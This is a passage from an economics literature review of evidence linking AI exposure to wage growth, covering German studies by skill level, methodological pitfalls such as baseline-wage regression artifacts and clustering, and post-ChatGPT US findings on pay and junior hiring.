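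Minimum wages may also affect the results, since they mostly raised pay in less exposed occupations. Studies that compare individual workers with the same starting pay avoid much of this problem.

But the two groups of studies also differ in countries, scores and years, and nobody in this set ran both kinds of analysis on the same data. How a study handles occupational pay trends seems to matter at least as much as whether it follows individual workers. The positive averages mostly come from comparing trends between occupations, and the worker-level study that removes broad trends finds zero. The main evidence against this reading is Engberg and colleagues' slope of 0.030 within narrow occupation groups, because comparing growth within a group also removes the group's trend. But that slope is only a little more than two standard errors from zero.

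### Did professionals lose?

The averages could still hide opposite links at different skill levels. Engberg and colleagues estimate their model of rising exposure separately for each major occupational group:

| Occupational group | All workers | Same occupation and plant |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | −0.030 (0.007) | −0.036 (0.009) |
| Technicians | 0.018 (0.005) | 0.018 (0.009) |
| Clerical support | 0.053 (0.006) | 0.129 (0.009) |
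| Service and sales | 0.105 (0.008) | 0.128 (0.011) |
| Craft and trade | 0.002 (0.003) | −0.006 (0.004) |
| Machine operators | −0.043 (0.008) | −0.055 (0.014) |
| Elementary jobs | 0.008 (0.012) | 0.025 (0.022) |

The estimates for managers and farm workers are too imprecise to be useful.

Here the link does change sign, since pay fell with exposure for professionals and rose with it for technicians. The gap between the two groups is more than five standard errors, or nearly three if clustering would double the standard errors. Employers report pay only up to a limit, which professionals' pay often exceeds, so more of their wages are estimates. That would more likely obscure a link than create a negative one.

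The change seems to depend more on the kind of work than on the level of skill. Office and sales work did well from exposure, while machine operation and professional work did badly. Clerks and machine operators usually have similar levels of training, yet their slopes are far apart. The least skilled group has no clear slope.

A second grouping gives a similar result. In knowledge-intensive services, which include accountants, architects and software developers, the slope is −0.024, and −0.054 for those who stayed in the same job. For a broad group of non-professional workers, from waiters to drivers, the corresponding slopes are 0.013 and 0.037. The directions are the same in the published article, according to Kjeldsen's *AI og effekten på jobs, kompetencekrav og løn*, a summary from Aarhus University, where two of the researchers work. Kjeldsen describes the winners as people with little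 education, but this is probably the same non-professional group, because the working paper groups workers by occupation, not schooling. According to the summary, pay also fell with exposure for workers who stayed in the same job but whose tasks changed a lot.

### Or did they gain?

Two other German studies find the opposite. Storm and colleagues use the same four requirement levels as Özgul and colleagues but call them helpers, professionals, specialists and experts. A doubling of local demand for AI skills was associated with 0.65 percent higher earnings for experts, about €403 a year, and with earnings up to 0.3 percent lower at the other three levels. Experts make up only about a sixth of full-time workers, which helps explain why the average change in earnings is near zero.

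Experts in accounting, auditing and sales gained more than those in the most analytical occupations, such as software development, so these gains don't seem to go only to people who build AI systems.

Storm and colleagues also split workers by earnings. In the lowest tenth, a doubling of demand went with 3.9 percent lower annual earnings and eight fewer days of work. Eight days is about 2 percent of a year, so more than half of the loss came from working fewer days rather than from a lower daily wage. Workers in higher tenths gained up to 2.5 percent. The researchers call these results suggestive.

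Gathmann, Grimm and Winkler (2024), in *AI, Task Changes in Jobs, and Worker Reallocation*, measure exposure by industry. They identify about 7,000 AI patents among roughly 7 million from the European Patent Office, then estimate which industries would use each invention, rather than which ones created it. Two accountants can therefore have different exposure if one works for an electronics manufacturer and the other for a hotel.

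Workers without a university degree had modest wage losses in exposed industries, whether or not they changed jobs. Graduates had no losses on average, and those who stayed with their employer gained. Few people lost their jobs, but many changed jobs, about half of them moving to a different and less exposed industry. Gathmann and colleagues compare industries, which avoids confusing the effect of AI with the pay trend of an occupation, but they could still confuse it with the pay trend of an industry. Makers of computers and consumer electronics have the highest exposure, and foreign competition could also hold down the pay of their less skilled workers.

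The evidence from outside Germany leans the same way, though not firmly. Fossen and Sorgner found the strongest links among highly educated Americans, and Storm and colleagues cite the study as finding gains mainly for college graduates. Albanesi and colleagues divide their cells into thirds by the education of the people in them. The slopes give the change in wage rank for each extra place in the exposure ranking:

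| Education of workers | Webb score | Felten score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | −0.014 (0.009) | −0.051 (0.023) |
| Middle third | 0.009 (0.015) | 0.027 (0.015) |
| Highest third | 0.034 (0.014) | 0.008 (0.027) |

With both scores, the slope is negative in the lowest third and positive in the other two. With Webb's score, the highest and lowest thirds differ by nearly three standard errors if the two estimates are independent. That is a clearer pattern than the study's overall conclusion of little evidence suggests. But the changes are tiny. Among the most educated, ranking 25 places higher in exposure went with a rise of less than one place in the wage ranking. Albanesi and colleagues also cluster their standard errors by country and by sector, and there are only six sectors. Standard errors from so few clusters tend to be too small.

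Georgieff's results differ because he also looks at pay gaps within occupations. In occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI, about the difference between sales workers and managers, the ratio of high to low pay grew 1.5 percentage points less. So the lower-paid managers and lawyers were catching up with the best-paid ones. According to the OECD summary, AI may help weaker performers most, but the gap would also narrow if the weakest left.

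### The sign at each skill level

The table below covers the studies that report results by skill. A plus or minus means the study gives reasonable evidence of a positive or negative link, and a zero means it finds no clear link.

| Study | Place and years | AI measure | Less skilled | Middle | Most skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Özgul and colleagues | Germany, 2012–2019 | Patents by occupation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
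| Engberg and colleagues | Germany, 2010–2017 | Abilities, rising over time | 0 | + for office and sales work, − for operators | − |
| Gathmann and colleagues | Germany, up to 2021 | Patents by industry | − without a degree | No separate group | + for graduates who stay |
| Storm and colleagues | Germany, 2017–2023 | Local job advertisements | 0 or − | 0 or − | + |
| Fossen and Sorgner | US, 2011–2018 | Four scores | Weaker link | Weaker link | Strongest link, sign depends on score |
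| Albanesi and colleagues | Europe, 2011–2019 | Patents by occupation | 0 | 0 | + |
| Albanesi and colleagues | Europe, 2011–2019 | Abilities | − | 0 | 0 |

Slightly more of these results favour the skilled than the unskilled, so they fit the theory of skill-biased technical change better than the German study of 2012 to 2019 does. But the studies define "skilled" differently. Storm and colleagues classify workers by their job, Gathmann and colleagues by their degree, and Albanesi and colleagues by the typical education in their cell. A graduate in a clerical job would count as more skilled by degree but less skilled by job.

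The German studies in the table conflict, since professionals lose in one and experts gain in another. Differences in the pay data can't explain this, because Engberg, Gathmann and Storm, with their co-authors, all use the same 2 percent sample of social security records. The studies cover only partly overlapping years, and their measures of AI differ a great deal. One measure rises when AI gets better at the abilities a job needs, and another rises when employers advertise for people with AI skills. The first could plausibly go with lower pay for professionals and the second with higher pay.

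## How much do the estimates depend on the way they are made?

Some of the results depend heavily on how researchers set up their regressions. In the German study of 2012 to 2019, the control for baseline wage could by itself produce an average link between AI exposure and wage growth of about the published size. The differences between skill levels depend more on the other controls, and most of these differences shrink a lot as Özgul and colleagues add those controls.

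### Comparing workers with the same starting pay

Özgul and colleagues control for the 2012 wage in every regression, because workers with unusually high pay tend to have lower growth afterwards. When exposed jobs pay more, this control can lead to comparisons between workers who had the same pay in 2012 but have different usual wages, like the statistician and the cook who both report $30 an hour in the American survey. Each worker's pay will then tend to return to its usual level, even if neither job has become better paid. This can happen even with accurate pay records. For example, a technician may have had a poor year and a sales assistant a good one with a lot of overtime.

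We can work out the size of the effect in a model where a worker's log wage is the sum of lasting pay and a temporary part. Lasting pay is higher by b for each standard deviation of exposure. Among equally exposed workers, a share r of the variation in pay is lasting. Everyone's lasting pay grows at the same rate, so the true effect of exposure on growth is zero.

1. Take a worker who earned 0.10 more in 2012 than others with the same exposure. On average, a share 1 − r of that lead was temporary. If r is 0.8, her measured growth will be 0.02 lower than theirs.
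2. Now compare two workers with the same 2012 wage, one of them in a job one standard deviation more exposed. That job normally pays b more, so she was further below the norm for her job than he was for his, by b.
3. Her pay will therefore tend to grow by (1 − r) × b more than his.

The regression reports this as an effect of exposure:

exposure coefficient = (1 − r) × b

If the pay gap b is 0.10 and r is 0.8, the coefficient is 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02. These values are only illustrative, but the result is close to the published 0.023.

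Statisticians call this problem Lord's paradox. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* recounts Frederic Lord's 1967 example of a school that weighs boys and girls at the start and end of a year. Neither group's average weight changes, so one could conclude that boys and girls gained equally. But among boys and girls who started at the same weight, the boys tend to end up heavier. *Lord's Paradox and two network meta-analysis models* explains that the two answers differ when the coefficient linking final weight to initial weight is well below 1.

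*Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* (Eriksson and Häggström, 2014) derived the same formula for a trait that varies by degree, as AI exposure does. The paper also simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 105 children whose ability never changed between two tests. In more than 98 percent of the datasets, a regression that controlled for the first test score showed a positive link between the trait and improvement.

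Eriksson and Häggström point out that the same data could arise without random errors, if high scorers truly improve less. The regression with the control would then be right. For wages, this would mean that well-paid workers really do get smaller rises, perhaps because they are near the top of their pay scale.

Sjölander, Gabriel and Ciocănea-Teodorescu (2023), in *Target parameters and bias in non-causal change-score analyses with measurement errors*, argue that the two regressions measure different things. The regression without the control measures whether pay grows faster in exposed jobs, and the one with it measures whether that is true among people who started on the same wage. Pay can grow faster in exposed jobs among people with the same starting wage even if it doesn't overall.

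Neither regression necessarily gives the effect of AI. *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* warns that leaving out the starting value does not solve the problem. Ding and Li (2019), in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment*, show that the true effect lies between the two estimates if the assumptions behind either one hold. Because exposed workers start with higher pay, the estimate that controls for starting pay is the higher of the two here. The upper end of the range would therefore be 0.023, but nobody has published the estimate without the control, which would give the lower end.

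### How much of the German estimate could this explain?

The published results allow a rough guess at r. In the simple case above, exposure and baseline wage together explain (1 − r)/2 of the variation in wage growth. They explain 7 percent in the simplest German regression, so 1 − r is about 0.14. A pay gap of 0.16 per standard deviation would then be enough to produce the whole 0.023.

The actual gap may well be that large. Average log wages differ by 0.47 between the least and most exposed quarters. If occupations are spread evenly, the midpoints of those quarters are about 2.6 standard deviations apart, which makes the gap 0.18 per standard deviation. So the simplest regression gives roughly the result it would give if exposure had no link to wage growth.

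This calculation is rough. Promotions and other lasting changes in pay would make 1 − r larger than 0.14. The gap among full-time workers may be smaller than 0.18, because the averages seem to include many people with short hours. But the group labelled as the least exposed quarter has almost exactly three times as many records as the most exposed quarter, so it may really be the other three quarters. In that case, the gap is closer to 0.27.

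Adding controls does not necessarily solve the problem. Comparing workers with the same education and type of firm reduces the pay gap, but it also removes much of the lasting variation in pay, so r falls too.

The same mechanism could help explain why the slope for robots is negative, since robot exposure is highest in low-paid jobs. It could also inflate the skill premiums, though it probably doesn't account for all of them. If r is 0.8, the mechanism could produce the entire 10-point premium for highly complex jobs only if those jobs paid about 65 percent more than unskilled jobs among otherwise similar workers.

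It could even create a false difference between skill levels. Suppose that pay rises with exposure by 10 percent per standard deviation among unskilled jobs, but by only 3 percent among skilled ones. With r at 0.8, the false slopes are 0.020 and 0.006. Their difference, −0.014, equals the published interaction coefficient for skilled jobs in the version with the most controls.

Engberg and colleagues offer the best reply to all this. They find a positive link in Germany without controlling for the baseline wage. Instead, they control for an estimate of how much each worker tends to earn, based on her pay from 2010 to 2017. An unusually good year at the start raises that estimate about as much as one at the end, so the control should not create the same false link. But they use a different exposure score, so we can't infer from their result how the 0.023 would change with their control.

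The American evidence is less reassuring. In *How Are Patented AI, Software and Robot Technologies Related to Wage Changes*, the link between AI exposure and wage growth becomes positive only with controls, including a flexible function of the starting wage with ten segments. The researchers also estimated the link without the industry and occupation controls, but never dropped the starting wage alone.

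A simple check would be to control for pay in 2011 but measure growth from 2012, so that a bonus in 2011 that was gone by 2012 could not affect measured growth. Özgul and colleagues do not report such a check.

### The gap opened early

The average German slope did not build up as one would expect if a spreading technology had caused it. Özgul and colleagues estimate it for growth from 2012 to each later year, and the table adds their results for older technology and for the highest skill level:

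| Growth from 2012 to | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Robot exposure | −0.014 | −0.022 | −0.028 | −0.033 | −0.038 | −0.040 | −0.043 |
| Software exposure | −0.005 | −0.009 | −0.012 | −0.015 | −0.017 | −0.018 | −0.019 |
| Highly complex jobs, compared with unskilled | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0.073 | 0.081 | 0.089 | 0.094 | 0.100 |

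The AI slope was already 0.010 after one year, more than 40 percent of its final size. It then rose by about 0.002 a year on average, and by only 0.001 in each of the last two years, when more German firms were using AI than in 2013. All seven estimates use the same number of workers, so a changing sample probably doesn't explain the pattern.

The other three rows also change fastest at the start and then level off. Robots and ordinary software had been spreading for decades by 2012, so it would be odd if they affected pay along the same path as a technology that was just arriving. Fading temporary pay would explain all four rows more easily. The formula reproduces the AI row if the pay gap is 0.10 per standard deviation and the correlation between a worker's 2012 wage and her later wage falls from 0.90 after one year to 0.77 after seven. Those correlations seem plausible for daily pay, but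 the study does not report the actual values.

Another possibility is that wages in exposed jobs were already growing faster before 2012. Özgul and colleagues report no estimates for earlier years, partly because Germany changed its occupation codes. Converting the old codes would introduce some errors, but a regression for an earlier period, such as 2005 to 2012, would still be useful. If it also gave a slope near 0.02, AI could hardly be the reason for the faster growth.

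### Adding controls

The difference between the slopes for skilled and unskilled jobs shrinks by about 60 percent, from −0.034 with the fewest controls to −0.014 with the most. For highly complex jobs, the difference shrinks by about 80 percent, from −0.049 to −0.010.

Controlling for education, gender, age, firm size and how routine the job is reduces the difference for highly complex jobs to −0.032 but leaves the difference for skilled jobs about the same. Both differences shrink when the regression also compares workers within the same region and industry, and again when it compares them within the same broad occupation group. If many exposed unskilled workers are in car factories, for example, and car workers won larger pay rises, part of the slope for unskilled jobs reflects those pay rises.

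These controls could also hide a real effect of AI, because comparing workers within an industry misses any pay increase they all share. This risk seems small for years when few firms used AI, so the estimates with more controls are more reliable.

Some of the slopes for women are unstable. In unskilled jobs, the slope for women is 0.021 with the fewest controls and 0.002 once the regression includes worker and firm traits. It rises to 0.041 in the third version, which adds the firm's pay premium and the robot and software scores, and is 0.023 in the last version. The third version relies on jobs where the three technology scores differ, and there may be few such jobs among unskilled women.

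The third version also leaves out about 137,000 workers, presumably because their firms have no estimated pay premium. Women make up 72 percent of the workers left out but only 43 percent of the sample, so the change in the slope could come partly from the change in the sample. Running the second version on the smaller sample would show whether it does.

It isn't entirely clear what the regressions by skill control for. A footnote in the study lists the share of highly educated workers in each occupation among the controls, but the notes under the tables do not. If the regressions include that share, they remove some of the difference between skill levels before estimating the slopes.

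### Standard errors and significance stars

Clustering the standard errors by occupation can make them much larger. In the basic version by Engberg and colleagues, the slope of 0.035 has a standard error of 0.004 without clustering and 0.009 with it. With clustering, the slope is a little under four standard errors above zero instead of about eight.

The workers need not have much in common for this to happen. If every occupation has n workers and the unexplained parts of their wage growth have a correlation of c, then clustering multiplies the variance of the slope by

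1 + (n − 1) × c

Engberg and colleagues study 136,296 workers in 365 occupations, or about 373 per occupation. Allowing for correlation between workers in the same occupation raises the variance of their estimate by a factor of 4.8, and a correlation of only 0.01 is enough to produce that increase. The estimate is then about as precise as one from 28,000 independent workers.

Clustering lowers the standard error only slightly in the paper's strictest version, from 0.016 to 0.014. That version compares workers within narrow occupation groups, which already removes much of what they share. One supplementary table, for workers who stayed in the same occupation, gives identical AI standard errors with and without clustering, although those for robots differ. The identical figures are probably a copying mistake.

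Özgul and colleagues cluster their standard errors by detailed occupation throughout, which may understate the uncertainty in their results on routine work. A gardening helper and a trained gardener always have the same task type in their data, but this clustering treats them as independent. The gap between analytical and routine jobs is −0.012 with a standard error of 0.004. If the correct standard error were twice as large, the gap would no longer be statistically significant.

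The mismatch between the significance stars and their printed legend matters more for the results by skill than for the average. In the second version, the slope of 0.030 for unskilled jobs has one star, which the legend defines as a p-value below 0.05, but its standard error of 0.017 implies a p-value of about 0.08. Of the 20 coefficients by skill that involve AI exposure, 16 have at least one star, but only 9 are significant at the 5 percent level.

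### Using a different exposure score

Engberg and colleagues repeat their regressions with the score by Felten and co-authors instead of their own. The link with AI exposure remains positive in all three versions, between 2.7 and 3.6 standard errors above zero. The check is useful because the Engberg index deliberately lowers the exposure of jobs with heavy social demands, such as nursing and management. It is not fully independent, because the Engberg index builds on Felten's method and both scores start from the same list of worker abilities.

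The result for robots is less robust. The robot slope in the basic version is −0.016, nearly three standard errors below zero, when the regression measures AI exposure with the index by Engberg and colleagues. The slope is −0.008, and could easily be zero, when it uses Felten's score instead. Both regressions use the same robot score, so how badly robot-exposed workers appear to do depends on how the researchers measure AI.

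Özgul and colleagues use only Webb's score, so nobody knows whether their results by skill would hold with a different score. They might not, because in the United States the average link changes sign when researchers replace Webb's score with one for how well tasks suit machine learning.

### Pay above the reporting limit

German employers report pay only up to a limit, and researchers estimate any pay above it. In the data of Engberg and colleagues, 11.6 percent of yearly wages exceed the limit. The limit probably affects the most skilled workers more than others, which could distort comparisons between skill levels.

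Suppose the true slope among highly complex jobs is 0.010, but 40 percent of these workers earn more than the limit in both years. If the estimates of their pay ignore AI exposure, the slope for that 40 percent would be close to zero, and the slope for the whole group would be about 0.006. Unskilled workers rarely reach the limit, so their slope would hardly change. The link between AI exposure and wage growth would then appear to weaken with skill even if it did not.

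Imputation can also raise the slope. Many methods add a random amount to each estimated wage so that estimated wages vary as much as real ones. If a worker gets different random amounts in 2012 and 2019, her 2012 wage contains a temporary part unrelated to her job. This adds to the baseline-wage problem.

Engberg and colleagues include a term for workers whose pay is above the limit. Özgul and colleagues mention no such term and do not report results that exclude these workers.

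They also drop the top and bottom 1 percent of wages. This can matter because the slope is small enough for a few extreme wage changes to affect it. If a worker's pay falls from €120 to €10 a day, her log wage falls by about 2.5. One such worker in every hundred would lower average growth in her occupation by 0.025, which is more than the average slope.

### Workers who leave the data

If AI pushed the weakest performers out of exposed jobs, average wage growth among the remaining workers would be misleadingly high. If those who left would have had wage growth 30 percentage points below that of the others, one standard deviation more exposure would have to push out nearly an additional 8 percent of workers to create a slope of 0.023, which seems unlikely. But the slope falls to about 0.006 on average after controls for required skill and routineness, and pushing out an additional 2 percent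 would be enough to create a slope of that size. Differences in the German test for job loss are at most half a percentage point, but the test probably misses most people who had no wage in 2019.

Engberg and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Their seven-year regressions need pay in both 2010 and 2017. Their regressions for average yearly growth have more than twice as many workers, probably because they include people with pay in only some of the years. Multiplying the yearly slopes by seven makes the two comparable:

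| | Basic controls | Same plant | Same plant and occupation group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in both 2010 and 2017 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| Larger sample, yearly slope × 7 | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0.019 |

The slopes are 20 to 40 percent smaller in the larger sample. This would happen if people who stayed in work throughout benefited more from exposure than others did, though the difference in the last column could be chance. Most of the link remains, so selection probably doesn't explain all of it.

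### The minimum wage

The national minimum wage, set at €8.50 an hour in January 2015, should have made the measured slope smaller, most of all among unskilled jobs. Suppose the law raised pay from €7.50 to €8.50 for 20 percent of unskilled workers in less exposed jobs, but only 8 percent in jobs one standard deviation more exposed. That would lower the unskilled slope by 0.015, almost as much as the published slope of 0.016.

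Controlling for the baseline wage removes part of this effect, because it compares people with similar starting pay. But the wage seems to enter the equation as a linear term, which can't remove all of the effect because the law affected only the lowest wages.

The yearly estimates are ambiguous. The slope for unskilled jobs rose by 0.005 in the year to June 2014 and by only 0.001 in the year to June 2015, when the law took effect. But the average slope for all workers rose slightly faster in the second year than in the first. The pay gap between highly complex and unskilled jobs also kept growing, although the law should have narrowed it.

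If the minimum wage affected the estimates, it made the slope for unskilled jobs smaller and narrowed the gap between them and skilled jobs. It therefore can't explain why the slope is highest in unskilled jobs. A reasonable test would be to leave out everyone who earned less than about €8.50 an hour before 2015, but the register doesn't record hourly wages, so researchers could do this only approximately and only for full-time workers.

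### Which findings survive?

| Finding | Survives | Weakened or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Wages grow faster on average in exposed German jobs | Controls for worker, firm, industry and occupation group; clustering; a second score and no baseline wage in Engberg and colleagues | Much smaller after controls for required skill and routineness; no test on years before 2012 |
| Wages grow more slowly in German jobs exposed to robots | Clustering; a different robot-pay regression in each study | Not clearly different from zero beside Felten's AI score |
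| Wages grow faster in more demanding jobs | All published sets of controls | The baseline wage may inflate the size |
| The slope is lower in skilled than in unskilled jobs | All published sets of controls, at less than half the original size | The baseline wage could create it; no second exposure score |
| The slope is lower in highly complex than in unskilled jobs | Keeps its sign in every version | Never statistically significant at 5 percent; imputed pay may contribute |
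| The slope is lower in analytical than in routine jobs | All published sets of controls | Standard errors may be too small |

The best-supported finding about AI is that, on average, wages in Germany grew faster in jobs more exposed to it, because two teams found this using different exposure scores and only one of them controlled for starting pay. The size of the link is much less certain than its direction. On skill, the estimates support at most the finding that wage growth rises somewhat less with exposure in skilled jobs than in unskilled ones, and even that difference could disappear if researchers handled starting pay differently.

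## Is the link different for generative AI?

The link seems to be different for generative AI. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, wages in exposed jobs have not clearly grown faster than in other jobs, and some studies find that they have grown more slowly. Of seven studies that estimate an average link between pay and AI exposure or use in these years, three find little or no link, three find a negative one and one finds a positive one. Most of them cover the United States, and none uses the German scale of required skill. When they group workers in other ways, beginners and low-paid workers mostly do worst. The German estimates for 2012 to 2019 show the reverse, with wage growth rising most with AI exposure in unskilled jobs.

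### Pay by occupation and industry

The simplest comparison shows almost no link. *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an article by Davis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, plots yearly wage growth since late 2022 against AI exposure for 205 US occupations, and the trend line is almost flat.

Average weekly pay rose slightly faster in the 10 percent of industries most exposed to AI than it did nationally, by 8.5 percent compared with 7.5 percent. In computer systems design, it rose by 16.7 percent. But employment fell by 1 percent in the exposed industries and by 5 percent in computer systems design, while total US employment grew. Average pay in a shrinking industry can rise just because employers hire fewer low-paid people.

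According to ProMarket, Christos Makridis and Andrew Johnston also find rising output, employment and wages in industries exposed to generative AI, although most of the extra revenue becomes profit. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that the gains were largest among young and highly educated workers. However, some exposed industries also build or sell AI, so demand for their products could raise pay even if AI did not make their own staff more productive.

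The link is negative in knowledge-intensive services such as finance, software and consulting. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) uses official US data on 3,092 occupation-industry combinations from 2018 to 2025. It measures exposure with the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, which are based on how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could speed up. It then uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in pay after 2022 in more exposed occupations with the change in less exposed ones in the same industry.

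From 2022 to 2024, median hourly pay in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure fell 6.7 percent relative to pay in one at the 10th percentile. In 2025 it was 4.9 percent below its 2022 level on the same relative measure. Pay in the two occupations had not diverged in the years before ChatGPT. By contrast, the average German slope of 2.3 percent per standard deviation would put pay at the 90th percentile about 6 percent ahead of pay at the 10th after seven years.

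The size of the American estimate depends on how the researchers weight the data. They give extra weight to some occupations so that the more and less exposed ones resemble each other in other ways. Their average estimate for 2023 to 2025 is a loss in all three cases, of 4.6 percent with this weighting, about 1.3 percent without it, and nearly 7 percent with another version of it.

*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* reports a far larger loss. In that 2026 study, neighbourhoods with more exposed jobs in 2018 had slower wage growth up to 2024, and one standard deviation more predicted exposure lowered wages by 0.436 log points (about 35 percent). It is hard to believe that chatbots had so large an effect within two years. The labour supply also surged in the exposed neighbourhoods, which could lower average pay there even if AI had no effect.

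### Jobs in which people use AI most

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, measure how much workers use AI instead of how much they could. Their score is the share of an occupation's tasks that people have done with Anthropic's AI tools. They follow the average real pay of 321 US occupations from 2015 to 2025. Their main result is that after ChatGPT's release, real wages grew 6.7 percent less in high-use occupations than in others, with no clear change in employment.

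Edlich and Slok's main regression almost certainly used the score itself, so this 6.7 percent probably doesn't measure the difference they describe between the 11 occupations with a score of at least 0.5 and the other 310. In a regression like theirs, the standard error of the constant usually equals the standard error of the slope times the average of the AI variable. Their table reports standard errors of 0.0009 for the constant and 0.0181 for the slope, so the variable should average about 0.05. The score, counted only from 2023, would average 0.05, while a yes-or-no variable for the 11 occupations, counted the same way, would average about 0.01.

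If so, the 6.7 percent is the gap between a job in which people do no tasks with Claude (a score of 0) and one in which they do all of them (a score of 1). The highest actual score is 0.75, for computer programmers. The gap between a job with a score of 0.6 and one with a score of 0.15 would be about 3 percent.

Other results in the paper support this reading. The loss is 1.9 percent with a cutoff of 0.4 for high use and 1.7 percent with a cutoff of 0.6. Edlich and Slok write that their main result lies between these two, but it is more than three times as large as either. They also report a coefficient for blue-collar jobs, which a yes-or-no comparison could not produce because none of the 11 high-use occupations is blue-collar.

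The appendix lists real pay changes from 2022 to 2024 for each high-use occupation:

| Occupation | Change in real pay | Share of US workers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −6.1% | 0.24% |
| Customer service representatives | +2.6% | 1.73% |
| Data entry keyers | +3.2% | 0.14% |
| Medical records specialists | +2.1% | 0.12% |
| Market research analysts | +2.1% | 0.33% |
| Medical transcriptionists | −1.5% | 0.03% |
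| Sales representatives (non-technical) | −1.3% | 0.70% |
| Database architects | −2.7% | 0.08% |
| Financial and investment analysts | −0.2% | 0.25% |
| Software testers | −2.9% | 0.05% |
| Statistical assistants | −5.4% | 0.02% |

On a simple average, real pay in the 11 occupations fell by 0.9 percent, compared with a gain of 0.4 percent across all 321 occupations. But nearly half of the workers in the 11 occupations are customer service representatives. Weighted by the number of workers, average real pay in the group rose by about 0.8 percent.

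The regression covers a longer period, which creates a different problem. It compares average pay in 2023 to 2025 with that in 2015 to 2022, periods whose midpoints are five and a half years apart. If a job's pay had fallen behind by 0.5 percent a year since 2015, the regression would count a loss of almost 3 percent as an effect of AI.

Three of the 11 occupations are software or database jobs, and technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. That could explain why programmers' pay fell, but it is unlikely to explain why statistical assistants' pay fell too. Apollo's authorship is a smaller concern. As an investment firm, it may have an interest in how the gains from AI are divided between wages and profits, but the pay data and usage scores are public, so others can repeat the analysis.

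Edlich and Slok also find that the loss was largest in low-paid jobs. Their estimates, again apparently for a score of 1 compared with 0, are:

| Pay of the occupation before 2023 | Loss in real pay | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.7% | 3.1 |
| Second quarter | 5.7% | 4.3 |
| Third quarter | 4.1% | 2.3 |
| Highest quarter | 2.8% | 2.8 |

Only the first estimate is more than two standard errors from zero. The gap between the lowest and highest quarters is 7.9 points with a standard error of about 4.2, so there is some evidence that low-paid jobs did worse, but it isn't firm.

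For service jobs, the researchers report a 24.3 percent loss but advise caution because the sample is small. The estimate probably depends heavily on medical transcriptionists, apparently the only service job with a score above 0.2. Transcriptionists' real pay fell by only 1.5 percent between 2022 and 2024, so the large figure mostly comes from extrapolating the trend line to a score that no service job has.

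### Starting pay and seniority

Starting pay usually responds to the market faster than the pay of existing employees. Azar and colleagues therefore also study starting pay, using data that the company Revelio compiles from online professional profiles and job advertisements. They compare more and less exposed occupations within the same firm and year, again in knowledge-intensive services.

By the first half of 2026, starting pay at the 90th percentile of exposure had fallen by 10.8 percent relative to the 10th. Revelio estimates much of this pay from advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and a household survey, so it isn't a record of what people earned. But pay stated directly in advertisements shows a similar fall of 8.7 percent.

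The loss was largest in junior positions:

| Position | Average, 2023 to 2026 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | −4.2% | −7.5% |
| Mid-level | −2.5% | −3.2% |
| Senior | −1.8% | −1.8% |

The estimates for senior positions are not statistically significant. "Junior" refers to rank, not age, and the fall was largest among junior workers over 40, so it was not limited to recent graduates.

The average loss across all positions is 5.8 percent, which is larger than the loss at any of the three levels. One possible reason is that junior positions made up a growing share of exposed jobs, which would lower average starting pay even if no position paid less than before. The regressions also use different weights and samples. Controlling for the education, experience, gender and race of new workers hardly changes the overall estimate, but these controls do not include rank.

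*AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, compared whole firms instead of occupations within firms. Starting pay in exposed firms fell by nearly the same amount for junior workers (6.3 percent) and mid-level workers (5.9 percent). The loss for junior workers appears in both versions, but how much worse they did than mid-level workers depends on which comparison is used.

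Exposed workers also changed employers less often. Azar and colleagues find that the rate of moves straight to another job fell by 2.8 percentage points more for workers at the 90th percentile of exposure than for those at the 10th, or 29 percent of its earlier level. The rate of moves out of work did not clearly change. Many people get their largest pay rises by changing jobs, so workers who move less can lose out even if their employer never cuts their pay.

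### Records of individual workers

Payroll records show a much smaller change in pay. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) use data from the payroll company ADP and find that salary trends hardly differ by age or exposure to AI. They suggest that wages may be slow to adjust, or that AI may raise pay for as many workers as it hurts.

Their update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), uses data through June 2026 on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. By then, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Older workers had no comparable gap. Most of the adjustment came from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed occupations were no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs.

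Average pay could be misleading when fewer young people start work, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues look separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Among new hires, starting pay had no obvious link with exposure for young workers and rose modestly faster in exposed jobs for older ones. The researchers describe all these differences as small compared with the change in employment.

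The results for new hires are hard to reconcile with the fall in starting pay that Azar and colleagues report. The ADP data record actual pay but leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which can be a large part of pay in exposed jobs. The comparison is also a simple one between groups of occupations, while Azar and colleagues compare jobs within a firm. Both results could be right if starting pay fell within firms but more of the remaining jobs were at firms that pay well.

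Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to official Danish records of monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

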